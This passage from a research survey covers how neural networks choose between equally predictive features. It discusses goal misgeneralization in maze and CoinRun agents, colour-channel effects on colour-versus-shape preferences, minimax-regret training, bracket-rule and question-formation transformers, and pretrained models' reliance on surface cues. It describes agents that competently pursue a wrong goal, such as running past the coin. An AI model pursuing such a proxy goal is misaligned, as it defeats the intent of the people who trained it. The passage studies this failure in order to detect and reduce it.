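Researchers can measure how often networks use each of two about equally available features by training many networks from different seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents this way to find an object in a maze. They wanted to explain an earlier experiment in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Much of this apparent preference for colour over shape depended on which colour channel of the image the agent had learned to use.

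### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay competent in a new environment but pursue a goal other than the rewarded one, such as a maze agent that walks straight to the wrong object. They call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible and may, for example, keep bumping into walls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same term for models that draw incorrect general lessons from their training data.

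Both works use the video game CoinRun as an example. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the training set was confounded.

The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. Under one explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*. Under the other, it is a "device" *d* that reacts to its surroundings in a fixed way without any goal:

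*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *p*(*R*), *p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *p*(*d*).

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on simulated paths in a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, −log *p* was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the paths were about 8 million times as probable under the first. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, so the second explanation fitted better. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in complex environments. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not explicitly represent a goal.

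The agents in these experiments have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward, and the two can learn different cues within the same agent. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made this wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it reached it. A cue preference measured from an agent's choices therefore describes the actor and may not hold for the critic.

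### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape by training an agent in randomly generated mazes from Procgen, a collection of simple video games. The goal was a yellow diagonal line, which was the only object in each maze and appeared in a random place. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem, which matched the goal in colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched it in shape.

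The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the agent clearly was not choosing at random. Langosco and colleagues also report consistent behaviour across several seeds.

This experiment leaves more explanations open than the one with circles and squares. An image classifier has to tell red circles from blue squares, but this agent never saw a wrong object during training. It only had to tell the yellow line from the maze, so it could have used any property that the maze lacked. The test also used a single pair of objects, so an agent that preferred the gem because it was larger, or that avoided red, would have got the same score as one that followed yellow.

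### A cleaner maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several flaws in the original environment. The program draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a maze of 25 × 25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. Shrinking the picture removed the line completely in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem in about a fifth. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

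Even an agent with no preference between the objects would reach the gem first more often, because the gem is visible in more levels. Suppose the agent goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses at random when it can see both or neither. If the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, the agent reaches the gem first in 50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65% of levels. This is well short of 89%, so the difference in visibility doesn't explain the whole result. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because an agent that often cannot see its goal may learn both to recognise the line and to follow a search rule, such as keeping to the left wall.

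In the simplified version, every maze had 5 × 5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. The researchers redrew the lines and gems in eight pure colours, and reaching either object ended a test episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained this way also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

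They measured preference as the share of 1,000 new levels in which an agent reached a given object first. An agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other, so they measured how often this happens by pairing the yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object in about 20% of levels, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

If accidents are equally common for both objects, an agent that always heads for the gem scores about 80% for the gem, and one that always heads for the line about 20%. A score of 65% then corresponds to heading for the gem in three quarters of levels (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%). A score well above 80% suggests that the agent is steering around the other object. The original 89% can't be compared with these scores, because Langosco and colleagues excluded trials in which the red line blocked the way.

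Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by average episode length. The average can mislead if an agent solves most levels quickly and gets stuck in the rest. Such an agent could average 200 steps with a median of 4, though this rarely happened.

### A hundred seeds and three colours of line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, changing only the seed. They tested each agent with the yellow gem against a red line, a green line and a blue line.

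Against the red line, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. Against the green line, most also stayed competent, but many preferred the line and others the gem. With the blue line, some agents were no longer competent.

A simple preference for colour or shape doesn't explain these results. Neither the red line nor the green line is yellow, so an agent that followed yellow should have preferred the gem to both. The two lines have the same shape, so an agent that followed shape should have preferred both to the gem.

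The backgrounds contributed to the difference between the red and green lines. Procgen's textures are not evenly balanced between the colour channels, so an object can stand out more in one channel than in another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike. The difference disappeared on grey backgrounds, but many more agents lost competence there.

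The 2021 result therefore depended on testing with a red line. With a green line, the same kind of agent could have appeared to follow either colour or shape, depending on its seed.

### What an agent sees in one colour channel

An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue one. Black is 0 in all three, so on a black background each channel contains the following objects:

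| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

The yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find it through either one. For example, an agent might use only the green channel.

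1. In training, it learns to go to a bright line in the green channel.
2. In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, the green channel contains only the gem. The agent goes to the gem, and the experimenter records a choice by colour.
3. In the test with a green line and a yellow gem, the green channel contains both objects, and they are equally bright. The line is exactly what the agent learned to find. It goes to the line, and the experimenter records a choice by shape.

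An agent that uses only the red channel does the reverse, choosing the red line over the gem and the gem over the green line. If the experimenter runs only the test with the green line, the first agent appears to follow shape and the second colour, although both have learned the same rule and apply it to different channels.

Shape still has some influence in this explanation. In step 3, an agent that went to anything bright in the green channel would have no preference between the line and the gem. An agent that prefers the line must be sensitive to shape, or to something correlated with shape, such as the number of bright pixels. The channel determines which objects the agent can detect, and shape can then affect which of two equally bright objects it goes to.

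The explanation is also less exact for textured backgrounds, where a red line still shows up in the green channel as a dark mark, which an agent might detect or mistake for part of the maze.

### What the colour channels leave unexplained

If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one mainly use the green channel, where the red line is invisible, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. In a linear regression, an agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its preference between the gem and the red line. The researchers call this relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they had expected.

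Measurement error can explain very little of the remaining 44%. Each test used 1,000 levels, so the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, whereas two agents with full but opposite preferences differ by about 60 points.

Agents that use both colour channels could account for some of the scatter around the regression line. Suppose an agent adds the red and green channels. A red line and a green line are then equally bright, so it has no preference between them. The yellow gem is twice as bright as the red line, so it strongly prefers the gem. This agent would lie far from the regression line even if it ignored shape. The researchers did not test this possibility, but they interpreted the many agents without a strong preference between red and green as having learned through both channels.

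One agent, called Agent-8894 after its seed, does seem to have learned something about shape. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The first preference suggests that it used the green channel, but then it should also have preferred the gem to the red line, because yellow contains green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned both to detect the line shape and to prefer green, with shape influencing it more.

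Results from another 100 agents, trained to reach a red line on a black background, are a more serious problem for the explanation. This line is visible only in the red channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. They tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the original red line in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

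An agent that prefers the red gem must either favour the gem's shape or avoid the green in the yellow line. Another result supports the second possibility. When these agents chose between a red line and a blue or green one, some reached the red line first in more than 80% of levels, so they apparently avoided the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may treat blue and green lines as walls. A yellow line could then attract an agent through the red channel and repel it through the green one. The balance could vary with the seed, because no training object contained green.

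Among the agents trained on the yellow line, those that preferred a red line to a green one lost some competence in that test, while those that preferred green did not. The researchers suspect that the colours of the maze walls, or of the mouse that represents the agent, explain the difference.

### One agent in 512

A white line is visible in all three colour channels, so an agent can learn to find it in more ways. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on white lines against a black background and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. They then searched the results for unusual agents.

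| Agent | Unusual behaviour |
|---|---|
| 439 | The only one to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent |
| 2875 | Worse than random when both lines were pure red, green or blue; strongly attracted to purple lines |
| 56 and 3824 | No preference for the white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel |
| 2505 | No colour preference, but highly competent in every test |
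| 9510 | Much less competent when the maze contained two white lines |

These differences are too large to be noise in the tests, but the frequency of one in 512 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Also, the researchers looked for anything unusual in 22 measurements per agent, and some agent will always be the most extreme on each measurement. They dismiss Agent-6406's apparent preference for cyan over yellow, yellow over purple and purple over cyan because its scores were all between 45% and 50%.

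Even so, small studies would usually miss an agent like Agent-439. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, a study with 100 seeds has an 82% chance of including none, and a study with 10 has a 98% chance.

The seed in these experiments determined both the initial weights and the training levels, so nobody can tell which made Agent-439 unusual. An experimenter could separate the two by training 400 agents, one for each combination of, say, 20 sets of initial weights and 20 sets of levels. If agents with the same initial weights tended to share a preference whatever their levels, the weights would be responsible. The weights and levels could also interact, because an agent's early behaviour affects which positions in the maze it learns from.

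Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their simple maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful general rules, and that objects in real images rarely have colours confined to one or two channels. They expect more complex visual agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

### Newer agents that mostly follow shape

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their maze agents relied more on shape than on colour. Each agent learned to reach an object such as a red cross or a blue ring. The researchers then placed each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects in new mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

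The researchers first trained one agent on each of 12 objects. On average, shape influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, but the result depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any feature.

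To predict such preferences, Brown and Young built a model similar to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises these values until the goal's total reaches a fixed amount. Each feature gains value in proportion to its strength. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If we ignore the smaller effects of one feature on another, shape accounts for 8.9/(8.9 + 4.5) = 66% of the value of a red cross, but 3.5/(3.5 + 4.5) = 44% of the value of a red diamond. These shares match the direction of both agents' preferences.

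The strengths come from the agents' own choices, so they are not an independent measure of availability. A better test is whether the model can predict the choices of agents it was not fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in sequence with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a prediction that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

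The agents trained on two goals also showed an effect like blocking in animals. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already use red to find the new goal, so it had less need to learn the new shape. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

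Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Since the seed can change whether an agent appears to follow colour or shape, the result from one agent trained on a red diamond is weak evidence of how others trained on it would behave. The averages are stronger evidence, though 12 agents is still a small sample.

It's unclear why these agents followed shape when those of Langosco and colleagues followed colour. Brown and Young used a different network and drew each object in a square of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes shape much easier to see than in the original mazes. But the squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze were almost as large, at about 13 pixels across, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

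The colour channels may have contributed here too. The walls in Brown and Young's mazes are black, so the floor has to be lighter. If the floor is white, red and blue objects are equally dark in the green channel, so an agent that used this channel could tell crosses from diamonds but not red from blue.

### Levels that tell the goals apart

A designer who wants an agent to follow shape can add training levels that contain both a yellow gem and a red line, and reward only the line, so that colour and shape no longer earn the same reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go to coins anywhere.

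Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, examined how an agent could learn the right goal from very few such *distinguishing levels*. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so an agent loses little by failing in rare levels. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that fails only in those levels loses at most 0.01, so training can stop without correcting it. The researchers proved a general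 version of this argument, which shows that an agent could learn the wrong goal, but not that it will.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. *Minimax regret* training minimises the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is highest. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so training concentrates on those levels however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent close enough to the minimax optimum also does nearly as well as possible on any other mixture of the same levels. This assumes that training can reach distinguishing levels and rewards the right behaviour in them.

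Existing methods only approximate this. They store levels in which the agent's regret seems high and train the agent on those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several such methods in three mazes. One of the mazes, *Cheese on a Dish*, is based on the experiment with the yellow line. A mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, which is on a dish in most training levels. In distinguishing levels, the cheese and the dish are usually apart.

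With ordinary training, agents in this maze pursued the right goal once about 1% of levels were distinguishing, while the other two mazes required about 10%. The strongest regret-based method succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. But this method was given the best possible reward for each level, which designers usually don't know. When it had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze, where the agent had to collect keys to open chests.

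When the training set contained no levels that distinguished the two goals, regret-based training succeeded only if the program could also create such levels by editing existing ones, for instance by moving the cheese off the dish.

*Cheese on a Dish* also isolates the effect of availability. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids. One grid marks the cheese's position, and in the main experiments six identical grids marked the dish's position. The extra copies add no information, so they leave predictivity unchanged. When the dish had only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made agents much more likely to pursue the dish.

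Longer ordinary training helped only a little. With six grids and 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

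## Two rules that fit the same training sequences

Two rules can fit the same training data, just as two visible features such as colour and shape can both predict the label. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. A network could label every training string correctly by either counting the brackets or checking their order.

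### Counting brackets or checking their order

Under the *equal-count* rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The *nesting* rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the two rules are

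equal-count: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*.

| String | Opening minus closing, after each bracket | Equal-count | Nesting | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
| ((() | 1, 2, 3, 2 | False | False | Training |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | Conflict test |

The training set had 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Half were true under both rules and half were false under both. Li and colleagues then tested each network on 1,000 conflict strings like the one in the last row. Their score is the share of these strings that a network labels false, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

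Every nested string has equal counts, so the only conflict strings are those that have equal counts but aren't nested. A high score is therefore harder to interpret than a low one, because a network that answers "false" to anything unfamiliar also scores 100%. Early in training, the networks did tend to label conflict strings false, probably because the false training strings were much more varied than the true ones.

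### Which rule the networks learned

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. An *attention head* is a unit that gathers information from other positions in the input. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained networks with every pairing of five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training data. Initial weights and data order had effects of similar size, and changing only one could shift a network's score by more than 90 percentage points. A design like this could have separated the two effects of the seed in the maze agents.

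All 270 networks labelled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but their answers to the conflict strings differed widely.

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Scored exactly 0% (equal-count) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Scored 90% or more (close to nesting) | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Followed the first symbol | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that networks either follow a rule or don't, with little in between, fits the one-layer networks well. It fits the deeper networks less well, since about 130 of the 180 scored between 10% and 90%. Only three networks labelled every conflict string false.

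The first-symbol group was unexpected. These networks labelled a conflict string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise, which gave them a score of about 55%. The score is above 50% because the conflict strings exclude nested strings, which always begin with an opening bracket. Among strings of 20 brackets with equal counts, half begin with a closing bracket and one in 11 is nested. Removing the nested strings leaves 0.5 / (10/11) = 55% that begin with a closing bracket.

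The networks could not have used the first symbol alone on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong label for half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on ordinary strings but not on conflict strings. Most one-layer networks did seem to pass through a first-symbol phase. But the single rule "true if the counts are equal and the string begins with an opening bracket" could also explain the results. It fits every training string and gives the same answers as the first-symbol rule on every conflict string. It resembles the rule "A only if it is red and shows a circle" in the circles-and-squares example.

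Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer networks followed the first symbol, but all 60 trained with it learned the equal-count rule. Weight decay also pushed three-layer networks towards the equal-count rule, but it pushed two-layer networks towards the nesting rule.

One-layer networks may be unable to learn the nesting rule. Whether a bracket is out of order depends on all the brackets before it, so one layer has to compute the running counts before a later layer can use them. This limit doesn't explain why two-layer networks learned nesting more often than three-layer networks, since a three-layer network can in principle do whatever a two-layer network can. The result is a problem for the idea that networks learn whichever rule is simplest, unless the simplest rule depends on the network's depth.

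### Forecasting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule without using any conflict strings. An attention head gives each symbol a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that symbol. The researchers examined these weights at the end of the string, where the network produces its label.

Li and colleagues call a position a *violation* if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In the string `())(((`, the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations in this string if its weight on the third bracket is higher than all its other weights, or lower than all of them. For example, the weight might be 0.4 on the third bracket and 0.1 on each of the others. They call a head *hierarchical* if it tracks violations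 in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both violations and non-violations.

A network that follows the equal-count rule does not need to track violations. It can classify this string as false because the string has four opening brackets and two closing ones. A hierarchical head is therefore a plausible sign of the nesting rule.

Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the conflict strings. Of all the networks that scored this high, 68% had such a head. However, two-layer networks tended towards nesting anyway, so the researchers also compared the heads with a forecast based only on the training settings. The table shows how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

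| Basis of the forecast | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 85% | 73% |
| General attention statistics | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings alone | 95% | 54% |

A network's settings are the best guide to which rule it learns when many networks with the same settings have already been tested. Attention patterns are more useful when the settings are new, but they still rank more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

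The general statistics include the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention in the string. They gave slightly better forecasts than hierarchical heads, even though they are unrelated to nesting. But a forecast based on them has to be fitted to networks whose rule is already known, whereas Li and colleagues could define a hierarchical head from the two rules alone. Both methods need a fully trained network, while a forecast based on decodability can use measurements taken before training.

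### Do the heads produce the rule?

Researchers often test what part of a network does by *ablation*, which means disabling the part and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues made every head give equal weight to all the symbols it could see. The effect depended on which of two types of hierarchical head the network had:

- A *violation-detecting* head always gives more weight to violations.
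- A *sign-matching* head gives more weight to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation. Otherwise it gives more weight to the other positions.

Ablation lowered the nesting score of networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if these heads help apply the rule. But it raised the score of networks with sign-matching heads, even though both types of head were associated with nesting.

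The string ))(( shows a possible reason. Its first three brackets are violations but its last is not, so a sign-matching head attends mainly to the last bracket and gives little weight to the three that show the string isn't nested. With equal weights, those three can influence the answer again.

These results come from classifying heads by their behaviour on conflict strings. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads identified on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on conflict strings. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to lower the nesting score. The forecast also uses ordinary strings, so the evidence that its warning sign works against the nesting rule is weaker than it first appears.

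A damaged network that answers "false" more often would also get a higher nesting score. Ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, which suggests it did little general damage. But its effects on ordinary and conflict strings were weakly correlated (0.24), so a network that still handles ordinary strings well may have lost something it needs for unusual ones. For the same reason, if ablating a head changes nothing on ordinary data, that is weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

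### Moving the first auxiliary or the main one

Linguists have long studied a similar choice between rules in English questions. A speaker turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "do" or "don't" to the front.

| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The cats do chase dogs that don't bark. | Do the cats chase dogs that don't bark? | Do the cats chase dogs that don't bark? |
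| The cats that do purr don't bite. | Do the cats that purr don't bite? | Don't the cats that do purr bite? |

The first statement fits both rules. The second is a conflict stimulus, and only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions formed from statements like the second, yet learn the right rule, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on sentence structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are.

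In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks on questions that fit both rules. The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, including statements like the second one. They trained 100 networks of each design and checked which auxiliary came first in the questions the networks produced. Most of the designs were *recurrent* networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state.

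Small differences in design had large effects. In one design, the median network put the main auxiliary first in 78% of conflict sentences. Replacing its GRU with an LSTM, another common recurrent unit, reduced this to 5%. In one design, networks that differed only in their random seed ranged from 17% to 90%.

Network designs that favoured the main auxiliary did not favour sentence structure in general. In a second task, networks had to put sentences such as "the cat near the dogs slept" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "cat", but the nearest noun is "dogs". In training, both nouns required the same verb form. On conflict sentences, the median recurrent network of every standard design chose the right form at most 4% of the time, including the designs that had favoured the main auxiliary.

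Only networks built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed sentence structure in both tasks, with medians of 99% and 94%. Networks built around incorrect trees had medians of 5% and 7%. The type of network with correct trees also learned to move the first auxiliary when the training data required it, so the trees didn't force the networks to follow sentence structure.

Transformers can learn the main-auxiliary rule without being given trees, but this may take a long time. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training networks long after accuracy on ordinary sentences had stopped improving. Average accuracy on conflict sentences was below 40% when ordinary accuracy levelled off, and eventually reached at least 80%. As with the brackets, networks of intermediate depth did best.

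Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's computation resembled combining words in a tree. Networks of the best-performing depth scored highest on this measure, while weight size and attention concentration did not distinguish them from networks of other depths. The measure may help in choosing a depth, but it doesn't predict which rule a given seed will lead to.

Which rule a network learns also depends on what it has to predict during training. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that transformers trained to predict every word of both statement and question put the main auxiliary first in about 76% of conflict sentences, averaged over five seeds. Some seeds reached 100%. Transformers trained to predict only the question did worse. The researchers suggest that moving the first auxiliary is simpler for the question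 alone, but that a grammar based on sentence structure may be the simpler way to predict all the words.

Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules within a single network. From a partly trained network that scored 30%, they made one version that scored 100% and another that scored 0% by switching off different attention heads. They used 100 conflict sentences to choose the heads. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so it probably did not create the rules. A network can therefore contain a rule that it doesn't usually follow, much as it can contain information about shape while classifying by colour. When they added 10,000 training examples that contradicted the first-auxiliary rule, they could no longer find a version that followed it.

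Which rule a network seems to prefer can also depend on how much of its answer one checks. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) found that an ordinary transformer favoured the main auxiliary as the first word, but its complete questions matched the first-auxiliary rule more often. They then added a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. The best version produced the complete correct question 32% of the time, averaged over five networks.

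### Runs that settle and runs that oscillate

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) asked why some transformers learn the main-auxiliary rule and others don't. They kept the training questions the same and changed only the statements the networks had to copy. Some statements were *centre-embedded*, with a clause in the middle, as in "The cats that do purr don't bite". Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end.

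None of the 50 seeds led to the main-auxiliary rule when no copied statements were centre-embedded, but most did when all of them were. Both rules still gave the right answer to every training question, so predictivity had not changed. The centre-embedded statements seem to have made sentence structure more available, since a network must track it to predict their verbs.

Small changes in the mixture could have large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the networks much less likely to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When 99% were right-branching, the networks reliably moved the first auxiliary. When all were right-branching, accuracy on conflict sentences was about 25%, the same as choosing randomly among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". These networks had not learned either rule in a form that worked on the new sentences.

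Some networks also switched back and forth between rules during training, even though their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues measured this by *total variation*, the average change in conflict accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|,

where *T* is the set of checkpoints, saved every 2,000 training steps. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points. One that alternates between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint has a total variation of about 60.

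The stable runs in these mixtures all ended close to 0% or 100%, so they had settled on one of the two rules. Mixed training data produced more unstable runs. An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training stops, so two seeds may appear to have learned different rules only because training stopped at different points in their fluctuations.

The number of different sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements also affected stability. With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the main-auxiliary rule only to sentences similar to those they had seen. With 5 to 20, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the main-auxiliary rule.

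Li and colleagues tested whether attention could predict which rule a network favoured, using 79 networks trained by this method. They looked for a head that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention in most ordinary sentences. From their figures, about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head (76%) favoured the main-auxiliary rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one (40%). Ablating these heads made almost no difference to which rule the networks favoured.

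It's unclear why this forecast works. In the ordinary sentences, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a network that follows the first-auxiliary rule could have the same kind of head. Tracking violations in bracket strings is much more clearly connected to the rule it predicts.

### Two peaks behind a sudden jump

When most networks settle on one rule or the other, their average score can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 networks with different random seeds on each of several mixtures of copied statements. When the share of centre-embedded statements reached 10%, mean accuracy on conflict questions jumped from near 0% to 80%, but some networks were still at 0% while others scored between 80% and 100%.

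If a share *p* of networks follows the main-auxiliary rule and the rest follow the first-auxiliary rule, the mean is

mean = *p* × 100% + (1 − *p*) × 0%.

The mean therefore changes only as fast as *p*, but other summaries can change much more suddenly:

| Share of networks that follow the main-auxiliary rule | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 100% |
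| 70% | 70% | 100% |

If the share of networks that follow one of the rules rises from 45% to 55%, the median moves from 0% to 100%. A researcher who trains only one network at each step could also see a jump from 0% to 100%, at a point that depends on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained transformers of different sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers. With 200 seeds per size, the most common accuracy jumped as the networks grew, while the mean rose more smoothly. In question formation even the mean jumped, so the share of networks that learned the main-auxiliary rule must have changed quickly between neighbouring mixtures.

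Mean accuracy, like average colour preference, can hide differences between individual networks. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some scored 0%.

The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the networks' loss instead of counting right and wrong answers, so the peaks weren't just a product of the scoring method.

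## Surface cues against linguistic features in pretrained language models

The transformers that learned to form questions started from random weights. Most language models are instead *pretrained* to predict words in a very large collection of text, then *fine-tuned* on a particular task with far fewer examples. By the time fine-tuning begins, pretraining may have made one of two features easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much pretraining a model needed before it relied on a sentence's grammar rather than a surface cue that predicted the label equally well.

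### Twenty confounded tasks

Their models were versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. They pretrained 12 models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

Each fine-tuning task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. A program can check a surface feature, such as whether a sentence contains "the", without analyzing grammar. A linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, depends on the sentence's structure.

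| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats who ate the fish are purring. | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| Cats who are eating a fish purr. | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| Cats who ate a fish are purring. | Yes | No | Conflict |
| Cats who are eating the fish purr. | No | Yes | Conflict |

The conflict sentences in the test followed different patterns from the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by memorising where the main verb usually appears.

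Warstadt and colleagues measured preference by the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic feature:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

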